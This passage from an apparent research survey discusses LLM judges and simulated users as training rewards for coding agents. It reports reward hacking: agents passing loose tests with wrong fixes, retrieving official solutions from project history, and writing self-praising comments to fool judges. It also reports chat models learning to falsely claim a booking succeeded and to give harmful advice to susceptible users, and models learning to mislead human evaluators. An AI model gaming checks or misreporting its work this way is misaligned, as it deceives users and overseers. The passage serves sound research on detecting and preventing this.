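An LLM judge could object to the copied function if it knew the original existed. But as Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, a judge that receives only the issue and the changed lines can't inspect the rest of the repository. Maintainers usually know the repository already, and they have to deal with the duplication later, when someone fixes a bug in one copy and forgets the other. The company Cognition tried to capture this knowledge in a benchmark called FrontierCode. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 open-source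 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building its tasks and writing the grading criteria.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, studied how much tests miss. It had four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and accepted each patch or requested changes without being told who had written it.

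The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code is bad. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, but an agent trained on tests alone would receive full reward for them.

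The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches passed the tests but broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the main change was that patches that would have failed the tests now passed them but were rejected for quality. Sonnet 4.5's gains were then mostly in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models, so a model can do well on tests without writing code that maintainers want.

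The size of the gap is uncertain. It was 18.3 points for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, 23.3 for the documentation tool Sphinx and 43.1 for the testing tool pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the difference between them could come from the maintainer as easily as from the project. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would inflate the 68% and make the agents look worse. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

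METR doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The models are also about a year old. But the study shows that code can pass the tests without satisfying a maintainer, so a simulated reviewer would have to assess what the tests don't measure.

### Choosing between two versions

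In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges share developers' preferences. They gave 13 judge models about 500 pairs of outputs from each of three kinds of work: completions from Copilot Arena, edits that developers had requested to highlighted code, and chat answers to coding questions. They knew which output the developer had chosen in each pair, and they showed each judge the pair twice, reversing the order the second time.

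| Kind of work | Best judge's agreement with the developer | Other people's agreement with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| Requested edits | 56.1% | 66.7% |
| Chat answers | 67.4% | 70.0% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The last column shows how often a majority of human annotators picked the same output as the original developer, which serves as a rough ceiling. Even people matched the developer on only two edits in three, so much of the choice must depend on personal taste or on knowledge of the project that the annotators lacked. The ceiling is rough because it comes from 30 examples for each kind of work, which leaves a margin of about 16 points either way for chat.

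The judges' scores are also inflated, because they exclude every pair on which the judge changed its choice when the order of the two options changed. If such pairs count as errors, the best chat judge's score falls from 67.4% to 24.4%, which suggests that it gave a usable, consistent answer on little more than a third of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4, the best judge of completions, was much more consistent, and its score fell only from 68.1% to 55.6%. Models trained specifically to judge did no better overall than general-purpose ones. The newest judge in the study was GPT-5, and later models may agree with developers more often.

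To explain the disagreements, Mittal and colleagues had a language model score each pair on qualities such as clarity and error handling, then estimated how much weight developers and judges gave each quality. For completions, judges put more weight than developers did on whether the logic worked and less on whether the code was explicit. In one case, the developer chose a completion that wrote out the starting case of a calculation, while five of the eight judges with consistent answers preferred a version that left it implicit. For edits, judges mostly checked whether the change did what the developer had asked, while developers also wanted the result to be clear. In chat, judges liked long explanations more than people did.

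So a judge could reward the working but duplicated click handler because it meets the request, and give too little credit to the tidier repair. These estimates depend on the model that scored the pairs, but they are consistent with METR's finding that maintainers reject a lot of working code for poor quality.

Judges agree with people more often when the question is narrower. The judges in *The Verification Horizon* often disagreed with people about web pages, where design and taste matter a great deal. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge only had to decide whether each of 115 bug fixes was valid. Its agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.57 overall and 0.75 on the 70% of fixes where the human raters all agreed, so it was least reliable where people were also unsure.

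### Predicting what a team will merge

METR did not test whether an LLM judge could predict its maintainers' decisions. The closest experiment comes from Meta, where an agent proposes changes that make software run faster, and people merge or abandon them. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) adjusted a judge's prompt to match those outcomes. A teacher model first reads each change and its outcome, and removes the examples whose outcome the code can't explain. The judge then judges the rest, and another model studies its mistakes and rewrites the prompt. This repeats up to five times.

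To measure the result, they used Scott's $\pi$, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\pi=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. On 17 recent changes not used in the adjustment, the new judge approved all 8 that the company had merged and rejected 5 of the 9 it had abandoned. It matched the company's decision 13 times, so $p_o=0.765$. Of the 34 verdicts and real outcomes combined, 20 were favourable, which gives $p_e=(20/34)^2+(14/34)^2=0.516$ and $\pi=0.51$. The judge's earlier prompt had scored 0.16.

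This is some evidence that a judge can learn to predict merges, but it comes from only 17 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.00 to 0.74. The judge also approved almost half of the changes that people abandoned. That was partly deliberate, since Meta's team mainly wanted to avoid losing good changes, but using the judge's approval as a reward would reinforce a lot of unwanted work.

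The judge's performance didn't carry over to other conditions. On 16 older changes, mostly from an earlier version of the agent's workflow, the new prompt scored −0.02, no better than chance, while the old prompt scored 0.50. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that a team must recalibrate the judge whenever the agent changes, which in reinforcement learning happens with every update.

No judge could predict every merge decision from the code alone, either. Reviewers explained why 57 of the changes were abandoned after review, but they mentioned a problem visible in the code for only 27 of them. Other changes duplicated existing work, had become unnecessary, or were closed automatically after a period of inactivity. An agent trained directly on merge decisions would lose reward for good code in such cases. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark of merge decisions in a library of formal mathematics,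 lets models answer "uncertain". A training system could leave such cases out.

### Review comments in daily use

Companies already use language models to review proposed code changes. *HalluJudge* (2026) reports that more than 4,000 engineers at the software company Atlassian have used its RovoDev reviewer for over a year, and that it writes more than 40,000 comments a month. The paper studies review comments that don't fit the code they refer to, and uses engineers' preferences as one measure of quality.

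Other studies have measured the share of automated review comments that developers resolve. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) reports 73.8% at the manufacturer Beko. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) reports 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot, a slightly lower rate for Cursor and the lowest for OpenAI's Codex. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) estimates about 40% for an older Google tool that checks code against the company's best practices.

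These figures don't show how often developers agreed with the comments. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything, and *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* warns against treating a closed discussion as proof that the problem was fixed. The Google estimate counts a comment as resolved if the tool would no longer make it about the later code, which an unrelated edit can cause. Only about 10% of that tool's comments in the review system received explicit feedback. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), where developers rated the comments on 38 proposed changes, the average was 3.46 with a standard deviation of 1.79, so opinions were sharply divided.

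*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) checks whether automated reviewers raise the same issues as human reviewers. It turns human review comments into tests that the original code fails. A coding agent then revises the code using only the automated reviewer's comments, and the reviewer succeeds if the revised code passes. In one case, a human reviewer objected to a database field's 200-character limit and asked for a field type without a limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested matching another field's 400-character limit, so the revision failed.

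Together, all the reviewers in the study solved only about 40% of these tasks. Some failures may come from the coding agent that made the revisions, and Zhang and colleagues found that the automated reviewers often made useful comments about other aspects of the code. But if such a reviewer supplied the objections during training, the agent would often be corrected for other things rather than for the faults that a person would have raised.

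*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports a best F1 score of 25.1% for its system on another benchmark, which contains 1,505 expert-verified comments. The same model scored 11.6% with Claude Code's general tools. The paper's system uses fixed rules to choose which files to review, gives the model a small set of search tools, and has a separate step to remove comments that the changed lines contradict. A simulated reviewer's setup can evidently matter as much as the choice of model, though both scores are low.

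Li and colleagues also cite a study of 3,109 proposed changes, in which projects merged 45.2% of the changes that only an automated agent had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. Poor reviews by the agent may be one cause of the lower rate, and another could be that maintainers leave the changes they care least about to the agent.

Reinforcement learning can also improve the reviewer. In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for comments that resembled a human reviewer's in meaning, or that helped another model reproduce the developer's revision. The second reward discourages comments such as "this code is too complex", which may be true but don't specify what to change. GPT-4 judged how useful the comments were, so the study doesn't show whether developers would find them more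 helpful.

### How a judge's biases would affect training

A judge's bias does the most harm in training when the agent controls what triggers it. The agent can choose how much to write, what to name things and what to claim about its work, but it usually can't choose whether the judge sees its work first or second.

Presentation order therefore mostly adds noise. In the experiment by Mittal and colleagues, counting order-dependent choices as errors lowered the accuracy of general-purpose judges by 8 to 24 points. If the training system shuffles the attempts, the order effect doesn't favor any particular habit of the agent, but good attempts often lose to bad ones and the agent learns more slowly. Scoring each attempt separately avoids the problem, but Gerek and colleagues cite earlier work in which separate scores were often equal, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

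Length is easier for an agent to exploit. A judge that prefers long explanations would teach it to explain more than developers want. Extra code has a less predictable effect. When Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added an unused function to Python programs in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Gemini 2.0 Flash approved more of the wrong programs (43.2% instead of 36.5%), while GPT-4o approved fewer (32.8% instead of 36.9%). Whether an agent learns to pad its code would therefore depend on which model judges it.

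Moon and colleagues made several other changes that did not alter the program's behaviour. They used 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions to beginners' programming-contest problems in each of five languages. The table shows how often three judges accepted the incorrect Python programs.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 36.5% | 19.3% |
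| A comment saying "correct code" | 49.0% | 48.2% | 34.7% |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 44.6% | 48.2% | 31.0% |
| A comment implying an expert wrote it | 39.2% | 39.8% | 18.7% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 17.5% | 23.5% | 14.5% |

Random names make a program much harder to read, yet all three judges accepted more wrong programs when the names were random. Even slightly longer names had this effect. An agent rewarded by such a judge could drift towards long, meaningless names, and a test suite wouldn't detect the change.

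The "correct code" comment shows how a judge can be misled when it relies on the agent's account of its work. The comment raised GPT-4o's approval of correct programs from 84.7% to 92.2%, but it raised approval of incorrect programs more. If every attempt in a GRPO group were wrong, the attempts with self-praising comments would get higher rewards on average, and training would make such comments more common. Comments that misdescribed the task instead cut GPT-4o's approval of correct programs to 60.5%, so a judge like this could penalise a good repair because of one careless comment.

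Removing all comments before judging would block these tricks, but then the judge couldn't assess the comments, which are part of what makes code readable. In practice, an agent also writes a summary of its work that is longer and more persuasive than two words. A judge that can't run the program can check the summary only against the code.

The training system can introduce similar cues itself. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed only the judge's prompt, for example by suggesting that one version of the code refined the other. Such cues made judges more accurate when they favoured the right answer and much less accurate when they favoured the wrong one. Irrelevant material in the prompt cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy on generated tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. If a training system labels the agent's second attempt as the revised version, the judge may favour it because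 of the label, even when it is worse than the first.

There is less evidence about whether judges favour code from their own model family. Zhao and colleagues test for this bias, but with cues in the prompt rather than by seeing whether a judge recognises code that resembles its own. Under GRPO, a general preference for one family would matter little, because all the attempts come from the same policy. But if the judge favoured the attempts that looked most like its own code, the agent would learn the judge's style, whether or not developers liked it.

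Moon and colleagues tested judges from 2024 and early 2025 on short contest programs, and two of the judges Zhao and colleagues tested were open Qwen-based models. These cues may affect current leading models less. A team that wants to use a model's scores as a reward can easily check this by adding a false comment to failing code and seeing whether the score rises.

### People make mistakes too

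Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too. Shahidi and colleagues had two teams of engineers judge 36 patches that had failed hidden tests and 20 that had passed. The engineers saw only the title, summary and code, and spent about five minutes on each patch. One team identified 3 of the 36 failures and the other 4. They recognised only 12 and 9 of the 20 passing patches as correct. The sample was deliberately hard, since the teacher model couldn't explain 25 of the failures from the code, but the results show how little a quick reading can reveal.

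People also respond to things other than the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that information about the submitter predicted merging better than any other group of features, for both human and agent submissions. A known contributor may deserve more trust, but this means merge decisions are partly judgements about people. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that maintainers had closed as low-quality AI work. Most maintainers gave no explanation, and some said only that the change looked AI-generated.

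Bias can also favour agents. Huang (2026) found in *More Code, Less Reuse* that agents' changes contained more redundant code than people's, yet reviewers expressed more neutral or positive emotions about the agents' changes. Reviewers might approve the duplicated click handler because it looks tidy.

A perfect imitation of developers would reproduce these faults. The simulated reviewer needs them to predict whether a project will merge a change, but should leave them out if the goal is good code. Human errors do less harm in training because different reviewers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. A single judge model can make the same mistake on thousands of attempts, so the agent can learn it.

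### How much do checklists, execution and repeated votes help?

Gerek and colleagues give the judge a checklist, or rubric, that reflects the repository. Before anyone attempts a task, an agent explores the project and writes yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3. A judge without access to the repository then decides whether a patch $p$ meets each criterion ($s_i=1$) or not ($s_i=0$), and the score is

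$$S(p)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i(p)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Writing a checklist cost about 25 cents and judging a patch half a cent. The researchers compared the scores with test results for 7,291 patches from fifteen systems. When one patch passed and another failed on the same task, the passing patch scored higher about 83% of the time. Most of the errors would push training in the wrong direction, although faulty tests caused some of the disagreements. Attempts by a single policy are probably more alike than patches from fifteen systems, and so harder to rank.

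The result measures how well the scores agree with tests, so it doesn't show whether maintainers would agree with them. Passing patches that resembled the project's original fix also scored higher than other passing patches, even though the agent had instructions to accept any correct approach. A coding agent trained on these scores might lose reward for a good solution that the checklist's author hadn't expected.

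Checklists make judges more consistent. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), three models from different companies applied the same criteria to the same answers, and their verdicts agreed with kappas between 0.74 and 0.84. When one model graded 30 answers five times, the average kappa between its runs was 0.98. Repeated votes from that judge would therefore change very little, because they only remove random errors, and the judge made hardly any. Votes from several models could remove a few more errors, but models that agree this often may also share mistakes.

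Running the code should help a judge find faults that reading can't reveal. The judges in the study by Moon and colleagues remained biased even when they had to write test cases before giving a verdict, so asking a judge to imagine running the code isn't enough. Even simple checks can catch serious errors. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) used a judge to compare a model's merge of two conflicting changes with the developer's own. On 292 cases that people had labelled, the judge never approved a bad result, though it rejected 35% of the good ones. Yet it accepted four of the five results that failed an automatic check of the code's structure. A compiler or parser could have rejected those before the judge saw them.

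## What happens when an agent is optimised against simulated approval?

A simulated reviewer can judge ordinary code accurately and still fail as a training reward. Suppose it wrongly approves only one broken repair in 64, the one that comes with a confident report that the Save button now works. An agent makes 64 attempts at a repair that is too hard for it. All of them fail, but the reviewer approves the one with the confident report. Under GRPO, that attempt gets an advantage of about +7.9 and each of the others about −0.13, so the update mainly reinforces writing confident reports. More of the agent's next attempts include one, and the unchanged reviewer wrongly approves more broken repairs.

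Training in effect searches for attempts that the simulated reviewer overrates. The reviewer's accuracy on a fixed sample of code doesn't account for this, because the agent's work stops resembling the sample. The result is usually called over-optimisation, where raising the score past some point lowers the quality it is meant to measure.

### How far can training push a score?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where that point lies. They needed a true reward to compare with the score, and human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its choices between pairs of answers. The researchers then trained GPT-3 models to please the smaller reward models and tracked both scores. With reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

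$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the starting model's. The logarithm is natural, $a$ sets the early gain, and $b$ sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. The peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, values chosen only for illustration, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when $d = 2.72$. It falls to 0.98 by $d = 5$, slightly below its value at $d = 1$, and to zero at $d = 7.39$. Beyond that, the model is worse than before training, even though the score it trains on may still be rising. A somewhat better reward model, with $b = 0.4$, would move the peak to $d = 4.48$ and raise it to 1.79.

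Simple random errors wouldn't produce this fall. Suppose the score is the true quality $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, and both average zero. Answers with the score $s$ then have an average true quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality, which is wasteful but never lowers quality. Quality can fall only if the noise is more prone to extreme values, or if the errors follow a pattern that training can exploit, such as the reviewer's tendency to overrate confident reports.

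The law comes from chat models that answered written instructions, and the "true" reward was itself a model's score. The law also fails when the trained model is still very close to the starting model. For coding agents, the shape of the curve is therefore a better guide than the specific numbers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same scaling law also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation. Span-KTO, which the Qwen team used on its engineers' logs, has no separate reward model either.

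Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the safe amount of drift to the amount of preference data. They find that the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the permitted divergence, the same quantity as $d^2$. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further drift brings no more gain and may do harm. Because of the logarithm, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

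This law closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Some prompts were about code, but the answers were single replies, and a 70-billion-parameter model again supplied the true reward. The law is most useful to a team that trains a reward model on developers' choices. A general language model prompted to act as a judge has no $M$, so the formula sets no limit for it.

### Tests under pressure

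Agents also learn to exploit gaps in tests, even though tests don't depend on anyone's opinion. The data company Snowflake audited 17,861 public training tasks that had passed the standard validation. For each task, an agent that knew the official fix tried to write a plausible but wrong one that would pass the tests. It succeeded on 5,351 tasks, or about 30%. One of these tasks was to rename the class `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, but a single line that gives the old class a second name passes all 20 tests.

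The company then trained a model twice on 4,889 tasks whose original tests were loose, once with those tests and once with stricter ones. After 250 steps, the model trained with the original tests passed them on every attempt at 40.9% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% for the model trained and graded with the stricter tests. Some of the fixes that consistently passed the original tests were wrong, and the model trained with the stricter tests did better on unseen tasks at every checkpoint.

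Shortcuts can spread quickly. In one Snowflake run, the training environment still contained the project's full history, and an agent could find the official fix by searching it. The share of attempts that searched the history rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares the sibling models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the same tool-use tasks and associates reinforcement learning with substantially more reward hacking.

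Agents can still find shortcuts after the obvious ones are removed. Before the training run described in *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team had deleted later changes from the project histories and disabled the network for tasks that didn't need it, but some agents still found existing solutions. Only 4.3% of attempts retrieved one, but these passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Training with a reward based on tests alone would therefore favour retrieving solutions.

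The team therefore added the behaviour monitor mentioned in the first section. It checks an attempt's commands, network access and file changes against a list of suspicious patterns, and lowers the reward when it finds a match. Periodically during training, a reviewing agent searches recent attempts for new tricks and adds any recurring ones to the list.

| Average over three versions of SWE-bench | Tests alone | With the monitor |
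|---|---|---|
| Passed without a suspicious pattern | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with one | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The tests had become misleading. A team that looked only at the last row, which is the sum of the other two, would have preferred the agent that cheated more. Without the monitor, the share of clean passes also fell sharply late in training while overall passes could remain high, much like the second half of Gao and colleagues' curve.

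These results aren't an independent check, because the same monitor set the penalties and determined which passes were clean. An agent that learned a trick missing from the list would count as honest. The reviewing agent reduces this risk, but only for tricks it detects.

### A judge that reads and a judge that clicks

The Qwen team saw a similar problem with static judges, which score a web page from screenshots and its source code. Agents trained with these judges wrote more and more styling and script code because the extra length raised their scores.

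An interactive judge tries the page out. One model plans a series of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and a program carries them out in a real browser and records the session. A second model scores images from the recording together with the source code. Agents trained with this judge scored higher on test tasks, and the length of their code stayed stable. Adding code to a click handler doesn't make a Save button look as if it works when clicking it does nothing.

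The planner writes all the actions in advance, so the judge can't investigate an unexpected error message as a person would. The judge is also less useful for code without a visible interface. In a separate experiment, the Qwen team used the interactive judge to select the best of four attempts for further training, which raised the model's score on a human-rated benchmark from 78 to 84. This result is encouraging, but the team doesn't report a comparison with a model trained on the static judge's selections.

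### Learning the simulated user's weaknesses

Training can also optimise an agent against a simulator that writes only the user's messages. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates training tasks with checkable results, describes an agent trained with a simulated user whose replies varied very little. The agent's training reward stayed high, but its performance fell when other models played the user. Making the simulator's replies more random reduced the problem. The tasks resembled customer service. The other users were also simulated, so the result shows that the agent had adapted to one simulator, but not how it would perform with people.

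Some of the tricks that models learn are crude. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model learned to write the next turn of a human conversation, and a small language model judged its replies. The trained model wrote very long answers, asked needless questions and repeated earlier turns word for word. It also put several possible replies in parentheses, presumably so that one of them would score well. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All the tricks worked less well when the judge was Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training.

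This model was learning to imitate people, so over-optimisation can occur before the coding agent's training starts. If a simulated developer has learned such tricks from its judge, the coding agent then learns to work with them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models in four kinds of conversation, with simulated users' positive and negative ratings as the only reward. In one, the assistant tried to book something for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Similarly, when a coding agent reports that the Save button works, a developer who never looks at its commands can't see whether they returned an error.

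In another kind of conversation, users asked for personal advice. Most rated sound advice highly, but a susceptible minority rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from the information it had about them. It gave them harmful advice and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the difference.

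A coding agent might learn to check its work carefully for an experienced developer but merely claim success to a beginner who can't read the code. An average satisfaction score could easily miss this difference. This is an inference, because the experiments by Williams and colleagues involved neither coding nor real users. They designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so their results show that training can find such a weakness even if it is rare, but not how often real users have it.

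### Can the same thing happen to human evaluators?

People who check programs also have predictable weaknesses. In a pilot study for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. The researchers therefore imitated human approval by rewarding a model during training for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements almost as strongly (0.59) as those judgements correlated with one another (0.63).

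Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the trained model's programs than for the original model's, although the trained model's programs were barely more likely to be correct. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the original model's programs and 47.9% of the trained model's.

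The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, its wrong programs misled people far less often. The model seems to have learned to write programs that pass limited checks because its original reward relied on such checks.

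The size of the effect is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiments. A companion experiment tested the model on questions about long stories, but the software cut the stories so short that the model usually lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model was not given the stories. After Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking.

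Chandna and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in the programming experiment. The software cut off about 30 to 35% of the programming prompts and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming training or the human study, so they haven't refuted the programming result, but its size is probably exaggerated. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

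### A tireless reviewer and a returning user

A simulated developer can read the sixty-fourth attempt as carefully as the first, which a person is unlikely to do. But like any single judge, it repeats its mistakes, while different people's mistakes partly cancel out.

In Aouad and colleagues' analysis, random errors in the comparisons change the law's constants but not its form. Inconsistent developers should therefore mainly slow learning, provided their errors are random. Mistakes that most developers share, such as checking only the easy cases, are as exploitable as a simulator's mistakes.

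Real developers also learn more about a change as time passes. Suppose the repaired Save button works on short documents but loses the end of long ones. A simulated developer approves the repair and the session ends, so the approval stands. A real developer may also approve it, then send an angry message or revert the commit the next week. Since users complain more often than they praise, real feedback is especially useful for finding faults in work that looked good at first.

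If a coding agent's repair causes damage that appears only after the session, a thumbs-up at the end of the session can't reflect it, whether a person or a model gives the rating. A later complaint helps only if the training system connects it to that repair and corrects the earlier reward. Training on feedback from real users doesn't prevent reward hacking, as Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions showed.

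An agent learns about its user during a session from their vocabulary, their patience and what they fail to notice. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. An agent has less to exploit when a separate judge scores the finished code than when a simulated user with a distinct persona also gives the reward.

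### What can a team change during training?

One option is to use several simulators or judges, because a trick that works on one may fail on another. If three judges give a broken repair 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, the average is 6.7, which could still be a good reward. A more pessimistic rule would use the lowest score, 2. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles and pessimistic scoring reduced the damage from over-optimisation.

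The results in *LOGIGEN* also support variety among simulated users, and tricks that worked on small judges failed on Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that a stronger outside judge can catch some of them. But models trained on similar data may all accept the same confident report, in which case neither variety nor a stronger judge helps. The test by Suh and colleagues also showed that an assistant can improve with unfamiliar simulators without people preferring it. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) instead tries to correct the simulator by training it to behave more like real users, so that it no longer goes along with the agent's mistakes.

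Running the code gives a judge the best evidence available in coding, but only if the judge really tests the program. The Qwen team built another judge for whole programs written from a specification, and it could read and run the files. At first it often just read the code. When it did write tests, they were often too simple to find real faults. Sometimes it repaired the agent's code before grading it, or gave reasons to disregard failed tests.

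The team rewrote the judge's instructions to stop this. The judge then picked the best of up to four programs, according to the original projects' tests, on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%. Even more detailed instructions lowered that share to 59.6%. A stronger model with the better instructions reached 70.4%, so even a good judge with full access was wrong on about three tasks in ten.

The Qwen team argues most strongly for updating the judge as the agent improves, as its monitor did by learning new patterns during training. But each correction may push the agent towards a fault that is harder to see. When Williams and colleagues removed conversations that a second model considered harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data didn't help much either, even when they made up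 three-quarters of it, though it made the model look better on safety tests.

Attempts to control length have had similar problems. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a correction for length didn't fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Snowflake found that length penalties improved its coding agent early on, but then cut its success rate from 60.0% to 20.3% within 100 updates. It is easy to notice when an agent writes too much, but a length penalty doesn't train it to recognise which parts the user needed.

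A team can also limit how far the agent drifts from the starting model, usually with a penalty like the one in GRPO. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't produce a better model at any given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Aouad and colleagues' law suggests slowly loosening the limit as preference data accumulates.

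Divergence is also a poor measure of harm. An agent diverges whether it learns to run the tests before reporting success or to search the project's history for the answer. Searching the history may take only one extra command, so a limit strict enough to prevent it could prevent useful learning too. The team can't use the training score to find the peak of the curve and stop there, because that score may keep rising after the true reward has started to fall.

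## How can a little real feedback check and correct simulated feedback?

To see when training has gone too far, a team needs a measure that training doesn't optimise. A few hundred ratings from developers are far too few to train an agent on. They can still show how wrong a simulated reviewer is, though using them to correct the reward is harder.

### Correcting an average

Suppose a team wants to know how often developers would approve its agent's work. A simulated developer reviews 10,000 sessions and approves 80% of them. Real developers review another 200 and approve 64%, while the simulated developer approves 79% of the same 200. The simulated approval rate is 15 percentage points too high on these 200 sessions, so the team subtracts 15 points from 80% and estimates that developers would approve 65%.

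In symbols, with $f(X)$ for the simulated score of session $X$ and $Y$ for the human one, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of sessions with only a simulated score and $n$ the number that people rated. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to yes-or-no verdicts and shows that the estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. The rated sessions must be a random sample of the same kind of session, though.

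The corrected figure is only one point away from the 64% that the developers gave. The simulator's generosity cancels out, and all it contributes is the information that the 200 rated sessions were slightly worse than usual. Whether that reduces the uncertainty depends on the variance, which *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n}$$

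Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the simulated scores and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the simulator's errors, $Y-f(X)$. With 10,000 simulated sessions, $\sigma_f^2/N$ is so small that adding another million would barely reduce the uncertainty. Almost all of what remains comes from having only 200 ratings and from how much the simulator's errors vary.

For yes-or-no verdicts, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the share of sessions on which the simulator and the developer disagree, minus the square of the difference between their approval rates. Two simulators with the same approval rate can therefore have different values of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. In an invented example, a lenient simulator and an erratic one each approve 158 of the 200 rated sessions. The lenient one's only errors are approving 30 sessions that developers rejected, while the erratic one wrongly approves 50 and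 wrongly rejects 20.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | 95% margin with the best weight |
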